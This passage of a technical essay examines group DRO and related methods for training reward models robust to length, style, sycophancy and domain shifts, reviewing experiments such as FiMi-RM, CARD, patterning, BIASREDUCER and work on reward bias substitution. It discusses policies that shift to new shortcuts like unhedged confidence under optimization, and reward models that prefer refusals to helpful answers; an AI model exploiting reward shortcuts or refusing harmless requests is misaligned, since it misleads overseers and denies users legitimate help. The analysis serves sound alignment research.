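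Singhal and colleagues also recorded the reward margin of every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth. Most margins stayed close to zero, where the loss is 0.69, so these models had not fitted most of their training data even after repeated passes. When they were confidently wrong about a training pair, it was mostly because they favoured the longer response. The classifiers behaved very differently. Possible reasons include noisy preference labels and the low-rank adapters that Singhal and colleagues appear to have trained, which update far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

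The number of epochs doesn't determine whether group losses vanish. Two epochs may seriously harm one reward model, even though five may be harmless for another.

### Rare comparisons overfit first

Zhu and colleagues explain overfitting with an example of three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first item wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. If it loses, the training loss is lowest when the third item's score is infinitely higher than the first's.

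We can follow the loss on this comparison as training pushes the margin in the wrong direction:

| Margin in favour of the third item | Training loss | Expected loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 3.66 |

The training loss falls towards zero while the expected loss on new data grows. If this comparison were a group, its training loss would be 0.007, and group DRO would shift weight to other groups. Moving the margin this far takes repeated training on the same comparison or a very large step, because a single gradient step with a small learning rate would move it much less.

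Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that updates the labels as well as the model. During each epoch, training moves each label from 0 or 1 towards the model's own prediction. The model still learns the true preference frequencies for pairs that annotators compared many times, while rare comparisons have little influence. They report that this improved reward training in both simple simulations and neural networks. For worst-group training, the method has a drawback as well as a benefit, since the rare comparisons may be all that a small group has.

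### On the first visit, training loss is test loss

The argument that one pass is safe relies on training using each pair only once. Let θ(t) be the model's parameters just before update t, and let the next pair be a random draw from group g that training has not used before. Because this pair had no influence on θ(t), its expected loss equals the expected loss of θ(t) on new data from group g, with no generalization gap to correct for. Training may then fit the pair closely, but this doesn't affect the group weights because training never uses the pair again.

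Over a single epoch, each group's weight grows with the sum of its losses on pairs the model has not yet seen. A group with high loss on new pairs keeps gaining weight even if the model has memorized every earlier pair. When every pair is a fresh draw, the convergence bound of Sagawa and colleagues also applies to new data, although it still requires a convex loss.

I find this argument convincing, but it shows only that the weights receive the right signal on average, not that the model can learn a group well from a few hundred pairs. It also assumes that the data is unseen, and ordinary training code can easily violate that assumption.

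### Equal sampling brings repetition back

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs in four groups, the smallest with 1,000 pairs and the largest with 80,000. The standard algorithm draws from each group equally often. If training stops after 100,000 draws, nominally one epoch, about 25,000 of them come from the smallest group. The model trains on each of that group's pairs about 25 times, and at least 96% of the group's loss measurements come from pairs the model has already trained on. It trains on at most 31% of the largest group's pairs.

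This could reproduce the classifiers' failure within a nominal single epoch. As the model memorizes the 1,000 pairs, their measured loss falls and so does the group's weight, even if the group's loss on new pairs is rising. None of the epoch results above extends to 25 visits.

Ramesh and colleagues' scheme avoids the repetition by drawing groups in proportion to their size and rescaling the losses to compensate. If the smallest group has a weight of one quarter and a 1% share of the data, the gradient from each of its pairs is multiplied by 25, but training measures the pair's loss before that update. The scheme makes training noisier, because about 53% of batches of 64 would contain no pair from the group, and a single mislabelled pair would have 25 times its usual influence.

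As a compromise, we could cap the number of visits at two or three, or reserve some of each group's pairs for computing the weights and never train on them. Reserving 200 pairs out of 1,000 is a large loss for a small group, but the weights would still reflect how well the model generalizes, however often it trained on the other 800. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups may also help, since it doesn't shrink when the model memorizes them.

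### Pairs that share a response

A pair can be new without being independent of earlier pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses, A to D, gives six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If the model has already trained on A over B, B over C and C over D, its scores will tend to rank the other three pairs correctly too. A low loss on those pairs may only show that the model has memorised the responses.

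Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset spreads these near-repeats across the epoch. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch solves much of the problem, because training then computes the losses for all six pairs before updating the model on any of them. But the six losses are still correlated, so a group with 1,000 pairs from 170 prompts carries less information than 1,000 independent pairs would.

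Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long prefix, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and kept each user's data in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Measuring a group's generalization gap requires a similar split, or the held-out pairs will look easier than new ones.

### The weights may barely move

Even a perfectly unbiased signal is of little use if training ends before the weights respond to it. Each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), so the ratio between two groups' weights after T updates is e^(η × gap × T), where the gap is the difference between their losses. For a tenfold ratio,

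T = log 10 / (η × gap)

The number of updates this takes, for a constant gap, is:

| Step size η | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23,030 | 7,680 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 2,300 | 770 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 77 | 23 |

One epoch over 100,000 pairs at a batch size of 64 has about 1,560 updates. With a step size of 0.01 and a gap of 0.3, the ratio between the weights takes about half the run to reach ten to one. This assumes that every batch contains all the groups. If each batch comes from one of four groups, the ratio grows at a quarter of the speed and reaches only 3.2 by the end. The gap also takes time to appear, since a new reward model gives margins close to zero, so all groups start with a loss near 0.69.

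Group DRO's weights start out equal, which already gives the smallest group in the example 25 times its natural influence. If the weights then hardly move, group DRO amounts to upweighting by inverse group size, the method that failed on MultiNLI, rather than to average-loss training. If an experiment runs for one epoch and compares group DRO only with average-loss training, researchers could easily attribute a gain from balancing the groups to the adaptive weights.

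The obvious fix is a larger step size, but this makes the group weights noisier. Suppose the losses of single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each batch has 16 pairs from every group. Over 1,560 updates, chance alone would typically separate the weights of two equally hard groups by a factor of about 1.1 at η = 0.01 and 2.3 at η = 0.1. The noise at η = 0.1 seems tolerable here, but it would not be with one or two pairs per group in each batch.

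### Smoothed weights on a clinical labelling task

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) tried to make the weights less noisy. They fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians with communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and to mark the supporting text. The task involves no reward model and has nine codes divided into 38 sub-codes, some of which are very rare.

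On Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by an average of 1.91 points for codes and 1.64 for sub-codes compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model seems to have gained about 0.8 points, based on the averages that Fodeh and colleagues give for all four models. Their method, STaR-DRO, improved both scores at every size. Averaged over codes and sub-codes, it scored 1.08 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20 higher than standard group DRO.

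STaR-DRO changes the weights in several ways:

1. It replaces each group's batch loss with a running average, (1 − ρ) × old value + ρ × new loss, where ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. If the noise in successive batches is independent, the running average has 42% of the noise of a single batch at first and 12% at the end.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so that the weights respond to relative difficulty.
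3. It uses an update rule that can set the weights of easier groups to exactly zero.
4. It converts the weights into multipliers on the loss. Groups with no more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier of 1, and harder groups get more, up to a ceiling between 10 and 30.

The last step matters for short runs because it gives a modest shift in the weights a large effect on training. With nine groups, an equal share is 0.111. If a group's weight rises to 0.156 and the ceiling is 20, its multiplier is already 3.0. Fodeh and colleagues say that their multipliers avoid downweighting easy groups, but this is only partly true. The method divides the loss by the sum of the multipliers, so the easy groups' share of the total still shrinks.

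Smoothing probably helped, since each batch had only three examples and most groups would be missing from it. But the comparison with standard group DRO changes all four features at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. A group missing from a batch also receives no signal at that step, so common groups have more chances to gain weight unless the batches are balanced.

STaR-DRO lowered the average validation loss across groups by 21.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and by 14.8% relative to standard group DRO. If both averages cover the same models, standard group DRO lowered the loss by roughly 8% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, even though it worsened F1 on the three smaller models. The worse F1 may be due more to the difference between loss and accuracy than to memorization.

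These experiments also don't test single-epoch training. Fodeh and colleagues trained for three epochs and did not turn on the group weights until the second, when the model had already seen every example. A reward model trained on this schedule would lose the main advantage of training for one epoch.

### Regularizers for a short run

If each pair is new, regularization isn't needed to keep the group losses from vanishing. It can still limit memorization when sampling repeats pairs or when different pairs share responses. Regularization methods differ considerably in how much effect they can have within a single epoch.

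A small learning rate is the option with the best evidence. It limits how much training on a pair once can change that pair's margin, and in Malik and colleagues' results, whether a second epoch helped or hurt depended on the learning rate. But too small a rate would leave a minority group underfitted, because that group has few pairs to learn from.

Low-rank adapters freeze the original weight matrices and train a small correction to each one, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 parameters, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training fewer parameters reduces the capacity to memorize, but the corrections across a whole model still have millions of parameters, which may be more than enough to memorize a group of 1,000 pairs.

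Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, has almost no effect in a run this short. In AdamW, a common optimizer, each step shrinks them by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.000003 and a coefficient of 0.1, the total shrinkage over 1,560 steps is about 0.05%. The strong L2 penalties that made group DRO work on images acted over many more epochs, so we have little reason to expect weight decay to help as much here.

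Margin penalties act directly on the reward scores. If we add 0.01 × m² to the loss of each pair, where m is the margin between its two scores, the best margin for a pair that the model has memorized is about 2.8 instead of infinity, and the pair's Bradley-Terry loss settles at 0.06 instead of zero. Soft labels also keep the best margin finite. Cohere gives its most reliable pairs a label of 0.999 instead of 1, which puts the best margin at 6.9.

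Neither method restores the information that the group weights need. If the model has memorized two groups, both settle at a loss of 0.06, so the weights can't reflect which one generalizes worse. Soft labels can even skew the weights. Cohere labels tied pairs 0.5, and the loss on such a pair can never fall below 0.69. The lowest loss any model can reach on a group given its labels is called the noise floor. A group with many ties would keep attracting weight even after more training could no longer lower its loss.

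### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these studies reports a reward model's training and validation loss for each group at each epoch. Malik and colleagues report accuracy by domain after each number of epochs, but not training losses. Singhal and colleagues follow individual margins, but only on training pairs.

A direct test could use the four groups in the sampling example, plus 1,000 held-out pairs per group that share no prompts with the training data. It would train the same reward model with average loss, with fixed inverse-size weights and with group DRO, for one, two, three and five epochs. Group DRO would need two versions, one that draws the groups equally and another that draws in proportion to their size. Two learning rates, such as 0.000003 and 0.00002, would cover both the range where extra epochs helped in Malik and colleagues' experiments and the range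 where extra epochs hurt. Several random seeds would be necessary because their two matching runs differed by almost a point.

Every 50 updates, the experimenters would record each group's weight, its held-out loss, and its loss on new pairs and on pairs the model has already seen. If the single-pass argument is right, the loss on new pairs should track the held-out loss throughout, while the loss on repeated pairs should fall below both. This gap should appear first in the smallest group and soonest under equal sampling. As it grows, group DRO's advantage over fixed weights should shrink.

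If group DRO does no better than fixed group weights in a single pass, even though first-visit and held-out losses agree, memorization can't be the reason. The recorded group weights would then show whether they moved too slowly to affect training.

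## Preference pairs grouped by response length and style

Group DRO can only protect groups that someone defined before training. The bird photographs were easy to group because every image had a label and a background. A preference pair has no class label, so grouping pairs by a surface feature such as length takes an extra step.

### Which response is longer

Preference pairs fall into two groups by length: pairs in which the chosen response is longer, and pairs in which the rejected response is longer. We could make four groups, as on Waterbirds, by putting the two responses in random order, labeling each pair by whether the annotator chose the first or the second, and combining this label with which response is longer. But "first longer, first chosen" and "second longer, second chosen" differ only in the order of the responses. The order doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends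 only on the reward margin, so the four groups reduce to the original two.

A third group is useful for pairs of about equal length, because otherwise a one-word difference could decide which group a pair belongs to. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, treat two responses as matched if they differ in length by fewer than 30 words. Such pairs make up 17,029 of the 74,508 pairs they use from the Skywork dataset, or 23%.

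The same construction works for any feature we can measure on a single response, such as the number of list items, confident wording or agreement with the user. For a yes-or-no feature such as refusing the request, the equal group contains pairs in which both responses refuse or neither does.

### Three levels per feature

With k features at three levels each, there are 3^k combinations. Consider a dataset of 80,000 pairs. For every feature, suppose the chosen response has more of it in 55% of pairs, the rejected response has more in 35%, and the two are about equal in 10%. If the features are independent, the groups look like this:

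| Features | Groups | Mean pairs per group | Expected pairs in the rarest group | Expected empty groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 26,667 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8,889 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,963 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 988 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 243 | 329 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 729 | 110 | 0.08 | 24 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 37 | 0.008 | 271 |

With four features, the average group still has almost 1,000 pairs, but the rarest has only eight. Sampling the groups equally over 80,000 draws would use each of those eight pairs about 120 times. With seven features, one group in eight has no pairs, and group DRO can't protect these groups because it has no training loss to compute for them.

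Real features are correlated, which makes some groups even rarer. Longer responses tend to have more headings and lists, so few pairs have a chosen response that is longer but less formatted. In the Skywork data, Wang and colleagues find 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response is a refusal. In 767 of these, the refusal is at least as long as the chosen response, so splitting on only two features already produces a group with about 1% of the dataset.

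An alternative is to group by one feature at a time and let the groups overlap. Seven features then give 21 groups, and under the same assumptions the smallest has 8,000 pairs. But an overlapping group can hide a failure on its intersection with another group. Suppose a model ranks 30% of pairs correctly when the rejected response is both longer and more formatted, and 80% of the other pairs in which the rejected response is longer. Its accuracy on all pairs with a longer rejected response is 62.5%, which looks tolerable.

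### Accuracy on either side of the length split

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report accuracy separately for pairs whose chosen response is the longer one and pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one. They trained reward models for one epoch on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tested them on about 5,000 more. The chosen response is longer in 58% of the test pairs.

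They compared an ordinary reward model with three methods for reducing length bias:

- The length penalty subtracts a constant multiple of the response's length from its score.
- ODIN gives the reward model two output heads, one for length and one for quality.
- FiMi-RM, their own method, first trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. It then alternates between updating this network and updating the reward model, with a penalty on the correlation between the reward and the network's prediction.

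The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Base model | Method | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.45 | 79.76 | 59.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.08 | 78.61 | 59.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.31 | 79.41 | 51.81 |
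| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.81 | 76.81 | 56.69 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 |

The ordinary Gemma model does worse than chance when the rejected response is longer. FiMi-RM raises worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points on Qwen and 18.8 on Gemma, while average accuracy falls by 0.4 points on one and rises by 0.9 on the other. With 5,000 test pairs, an average near 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so both changes in the average could be sampling noise. The worst-group gains are too large for that, although the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

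None of these methods is group DRO. They remove the statistical link between length and reward without computing a separate loss for each side of the split. A worst-group objective would target the loss on pairs with a longer rejected response. Inverse-size weights would achieve little here because that group, although the reward model does badly on it, isn't small. They would only raise its share of the weight from 0.42 to 0.5.

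Zhao and colleagues also find that length bias is stronger among short responses, with the reward rising almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and the relation flattening above that. A fixed threshold on length difference would therefore group together pairs that length affects very differently, because fifty extra tokens matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

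### Sycophancy and a shortcut in shoe reviews

The same approach works for features that are harder to count. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted two shortcuts in training data and weakened them at test time.

For sycophancy, each prompt contained a question and the user's guess at the answer. When the guess was right, "Yes, you are right." was added before the preferred response with probability 0.8. When the guess was wrong, the phrase was added before the rejected response with probability 0.2. Agreement therefore usually coincided with correctness. In the test data, the first probability ranged from 0.8 down to 0.1, and the second rose as the first fell.

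The preference pairs for concept bias came from shoe reviews. In each pair, the preferred response names the review's sentiment correctly and the rejected one gets it wrong. All positive training reviews were about colour and all negative ones about size. The test data ranged from the same arrangement to the exact reverse.

The ordinary reward model was a small network trained on embeddings from BERT, so these results are some distance from a reward model with billions of parameters. CRM, an existing method, adds a penalty that encourages the same scores whatever the value of the spurious feature. CARD, the method that Ng and colleagues propose, learns two sets of hidden variables, one of which it forces to be independent of the spurious feature, and trains the reward model on that set alone. Worst-case accuracy was:

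| Method | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The worst case here is the lowest accuracy over all levels of the shortcut, which is related to the lowest accuracy over groups. Each test set mixes pairs that follow the shortcut with pairs that conflict with it. If accuracy on each kind stays fixed, overall accuracy changes linearly with their proportions, so the lowest value occurs at one end of the range. In the concept experiment, that end contains only pairs that conflict with the shortcut, so 0.31 is the ordinary model's accuracy on them. The sycophancy range stops at 0.1, so the 0.47 figure still includes some pairs that follow the shortcut.

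CARD raised worst-case accuracy on the shoe reviews from 0.31 to 0.60. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of hidden variables, including the spurious ones, it reached 0.55. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new representation, and only 0.05 from leaving out the spurious variables. Leaving them out mattered more for a separate measure, concept bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

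### A separate weight for every pair

Wang and colleagues weight each training pair individually instead of grouping pairs. Their method, patterning, bases each weight on an estimate of how the pair affects the model's loss on chosen benchmark splits. They use the three splits of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one in the Easy split, shorter or less formatted in the Hard split, and matched in style in the Normal split.

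The method has six steps:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way. The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B and one epoch of Skywork data.
2. Draw 400 slightly different versions of the trained model, using a noisy form of gradient descent that stays close to the original parameters.
3. Record each version's loss on every training pair and on every benchmark split.
4. For each pair and split, compute the susceptibility, which is minus the covariance between the split's loss and the pair's loss (measured relative to the mean training loss).
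5. Choose a target change in the split losses, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it.
6. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

As a made-up example of the covariance, suppose there are only four versions of the model, and a pair's relative loss in them is 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The Hard loss is 1.10, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.90, so it falls as the pair's loss falls. The covariance is 0.0125 and the susceptibility is −0.0125, which predicts that more weight on this pair will lower the Hard loss. The Easy loss rises as the pair's loss falls, from 0.28 through 0.29 and 0.31 to 0.32. Its susceptibility is +0.0025, so more weight on the pair should raise the Easy loss slightly.

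That is the direction Wang and colleagues want. Their first target is (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, which asks for a higher Easy loss and lower losses on the other two splits. The weight of a pair is

weight = 1 + α × score

where α sets the strength of the intervention. The score is high when the pair's susceptibilities point in the direction of the target, after a correction for correlations between the splits. A second target uses fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five domains.

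The weights are negative for 5.3% of pairs under the first target and 18.1% under the second. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the absolute weight, which they describe as a heuristic. Swapping the labels of a pair with margin m multiplies the intended gradient by e^m, so a pair with a margin of 3 has about 20 times the intended effect.

Mean accuracies over five random seeds, in per cent, were:

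| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss target raises accuracy on the worst split by 14.2 points and lowers accuracy on Easy by almost the same amount. If we instead treat all fifteen combinations of domain and split as groups, the fifteen-loss target does slightly better. The lowest accuracy under ordinary training is 21.4%, on Hard mathematics. Under both targets the lowest is on Hard code, at 29.4% with the three-loss target and 31.2% with the fifteen-loss target. Accuracy on code hardly changes under either target, while accuracy on Hard chat rises from 29.9% to 65.9% with the three-loss target.

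Length alone doesn't account for these weights. Their correlation with the difference in word count is −0.228, so a linear relation with length explains only about 5% of their variance. Wang and colleagues also built weights from length alone and scaled them to match the original weights. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%. Easy became the worst split, only about 4 points above Hard's earlier accuracy, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

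Patterning differs from group DRO in ways that affect how far these results carry over. Group DRO updates a few group weights at every step in response to training losses, while patterning computes tens of thousands of weights once, before retraining. The three-loss target deliberately raises the loss of an easy group, which group DRO may allow but never aims for. Group DRO also adds little computation to training, whereas estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The resulting weights can be reused within a model family, so this computation can serve several models. Without being recomputed, the three-loss weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

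Wang and colleagues retrained for only one epoch, so the tendency of fixed weights to lose their effect over long training is probably a minor concern here. The evaluation is a more serious concern because the RM-Bench losses that define the target come from the same benchmark used to measure success. RewardBench 2 is independent of the target losses, but they consulted it when choosing the target and α. They acknowledge that this makes it validation data rather than a held-out test.

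Neither Zhao and colleagues, Ng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used group DRO to train a reward model on groups defined by length, style or sycophancy, so how much of these gains it would achieve is an open question.

### When the longer response is better

One objection to all of these methods, which Zhao and colleagues concede, is that length sometimes reflects quality. People often prefer a thorough explanation to a vague one, and some prompts ask for a long answer. Forcing equal accuracy across the length split could therefore discard useful evidence.

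We can estimate how much accuracy is lost by ignoring length when it is only weakly informative. Suppose the longer response is better 58% of the time, independently of all other evidence. The best model then adds log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 to the longer response's score. Ignoring length changes the ranking only when the other evidence favours the shorter response by less than 0.32. In those pairs, the longer response has a 50% to 58% chance of being better, so ignoring length lowers expected accuracy by at most 16 points and by about 8 on average. If these are a tenth of all pairs, overall accuracy drops by about 0.8 points, which is consistent with the small changes in the average that Zhao and colleagues observed.

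Accuracy can drop much more where length is strongly informative, as Wang and colleagues found. RM-Bench includes questions that look alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which the right response is to answer and the wrong one is to refuse. With the three-loss target, accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

They traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen response is more than twice as long. These pairs had a mean weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the dataset, and the method had swapped the labels on 27% of them. A useful answer is naturally longer than a one-line refusal, so weights that discourage length in these pairs also discourage helpfulness.

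When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, accuracy on the Easy questions recovered to 83.0%. Overall Hard accuracy rose slightly to 57.0%, and RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at 76.0%. This suggests that group DRO should not group pairs by length alone. A separate group for refusals would at least make the damage visible, and group DRO would give that group more weight if its loss rose.

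Equal accuracy is also a doubtful goal when length bias comes from the annotators. Suppose the better response is longer in exactly half of all pairs, but annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 16% of the cases where the shorter one is better. The chosen response is then longer in 58% of pairs. About 14% of those pairs are mislabeled, while every pair with a longer rejected response is labeled correctly.

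A reward model that ranks purely by quality would therefore score 86% on the first group, where the chosen response is longer, and 100% on the second. Its loss would be higher on the first group, so group DRO would shift weight towards that group and make the model favour length again. Equal accuracies on the two groups therefore don't show that a model has stopped using length. The ordinary models that Zhao and colleagues tested are far from this pattern, since their accuracy is much lower when the rejected response is longer.

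### Suppressing one feature can strengthen another

The second objection is that a reward model, or a policy trained on it, may switch to a different shortcut. Suppose the chosen response sounds more confident in 70% of pairs in each length group. A model that ranks by confidence alone would score 70% on both groups, which is better than any worst-group result Zhao and colleagues report. But it would misrank every pair in which the chosen response sounds less confident.

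Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give an example from reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to response length from the reward. They tried no penalty and two strengths, with four random seeds each. The results for no penalty and the strongest penalty were:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
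|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty kept confidence and accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the unhedged responses as more confident.

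I find the evidence for harm stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15, and part of that fall may come from shorter responses leaving out useful intermediate steps. The experiment also changed a policy's reward rather than training a reward model on length groups, which might have a different effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always show whether a correction has removed a bias or merely moved it. They construct several starting policies for which every such score is identical, yet the same correction raises the true reward for some and lowers it for others. Worst-group accuracy on held-out pairs is such a score, so the result applies to group methods too. Splitting the test set by confidence would expose the confidence-only model in the example, but not a shortcut that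 matters only once a policy starts to optimize the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing length correction on five reward models. Pooled over all prompts in one set, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter responses, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer responses. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so the pooled correlation is the wrong measure for it. Preference pairs avoid this particular problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

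Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the responses a policy produces after optimization. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without side effects.

### Correcting several features at once

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, offer a partial reply to both objections. Their method edits only the final linear layer of a trained reward model. For each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they estimate a direction C in the model's internal state along which the attribute varies. They then change the layer's weights w to

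w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w·C measures how much the score depends on the attribute's direction. Setting λ to 1 removes this dependence completely, and a smaller value removes part of it.

To avoid removing too much useful information, Liu and colleagues choose the λ for each attribute that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs within a fixed limit. If length is valuable evidence on those pairs, the limit restricts how much of it the edit can remove. This protects average accuracy, but accuracy on a small group such as the refusals could still fall without the overall loss exceeding the limit.

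To address substitution, one version of the method combines edits for several attributes. It chooses them separately for each new dataset, without knowing which responses people preferred. It ranks attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Reward model | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM | One edit | Several edits |
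|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 59.96 | 65.29 | 64.38 | 66.92 |
| GRM-3B | 48.93 | 52.50 | 52.98 | 54.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.64 | 49.08 | 53.47 | 55.38 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.25 | 60.84 | 62.65 | 63.93 |
| GRM-8B | 50.89 | 56.02 | 60.11 | 63.90 |
| Mean | 52.53 | 56.75 | 58.72 | 60.84 |

RRM is an existing method that trains on rebalanced data. Combining several edits beat using a single edit on every model, by 2.1 points on average, so most of the gain comes from the first edit. The combined edits also raised accuracy by an average of 18.0 points on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and by 6.9 points on a third bias benchmark.

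The Hard split contains only pairs in which style works against the better answer, so these figures don't show average accuracy. Patterning lost as much accuracy on the Easy split as it gained on Hard, and Hard scores alone can't rule out the same tradeoff here.

Liu and colleagues tested their edited Mistral reward model under optimization, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, using it for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning with two policies. A separate language model rated the responses as less verbose and less sycophantic, with comparable quality. It did not rate confidence, which the method can also edit and which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

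## Preference pairs grouped by prompt domain

The prompt usually shows whether a preference pair concerns mathematics, code or a request for harmful information, so a single reward model can apply a different standard in each domain if it has the capacity to learn them all. Length groups don't allow this, because they depend on which response the annotator chose, and nobody can tell which group a new pair belongs to before seeing its label. But people label some domains much less consistently than others, so a high loss on a domain may mean either that the model has learned it badly or that the labels are noisy.

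### Helpfulness against harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of preference pairs collected at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. The main dataset has about 96,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs.

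The reward models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters and typically trained for one epoch. One experiment fixed the total at 42,000 pairs and varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on one domain alone did much worse than chance on the other, probably because a polite refusal tends to be the preferred response in the harmlessness data and the rejected one in the helpfulness data. Models trained on a mixture learned both domains, and the accuracy of larger models depended less on the proportions.

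Bai and colleagues also tried weighting the losses:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Bai and colleagues set λ, the weight on the harmlessness loss, to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. If each loss is a sum over pairs, the two domains have equal influence when λ is about 2.2, and harmlessness has 82% of the weight when λ is 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the prompt first and then choose a score to suit it, and that larger models do this better.

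These weights are fixed in advance, unlike those in group DRO, but a large model that barely responds to a tenfold change in λ probably wouldn't respond much to adaptive weights either. The conflict may be unusual. When Bai and colleagues mixed in pairs about summary quality, large models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They conclude that models trained on both domains often do worse than models trained on one. The drop on helpfulness looks small, since the unweighted mean over their 17 helpfulness tasks is 51.3% for models trained on helpfulness alone and 50.3% for models trained on both.

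The harmlessness-only models beat the helpfulness-only and mixed models on tasks where the wrong response is superficially attractive. On one such task they scored 74.3%, compared with 23.5% for helpfulness-only models and 21.4% for mixed ones. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes models more robust. But the same models scored 17.8% on an easy chat task where helpfulness-only models scored 87.4%, so they may simply give higher rewards to whichever response looks less helpful.

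### A domain with nothing left to learn

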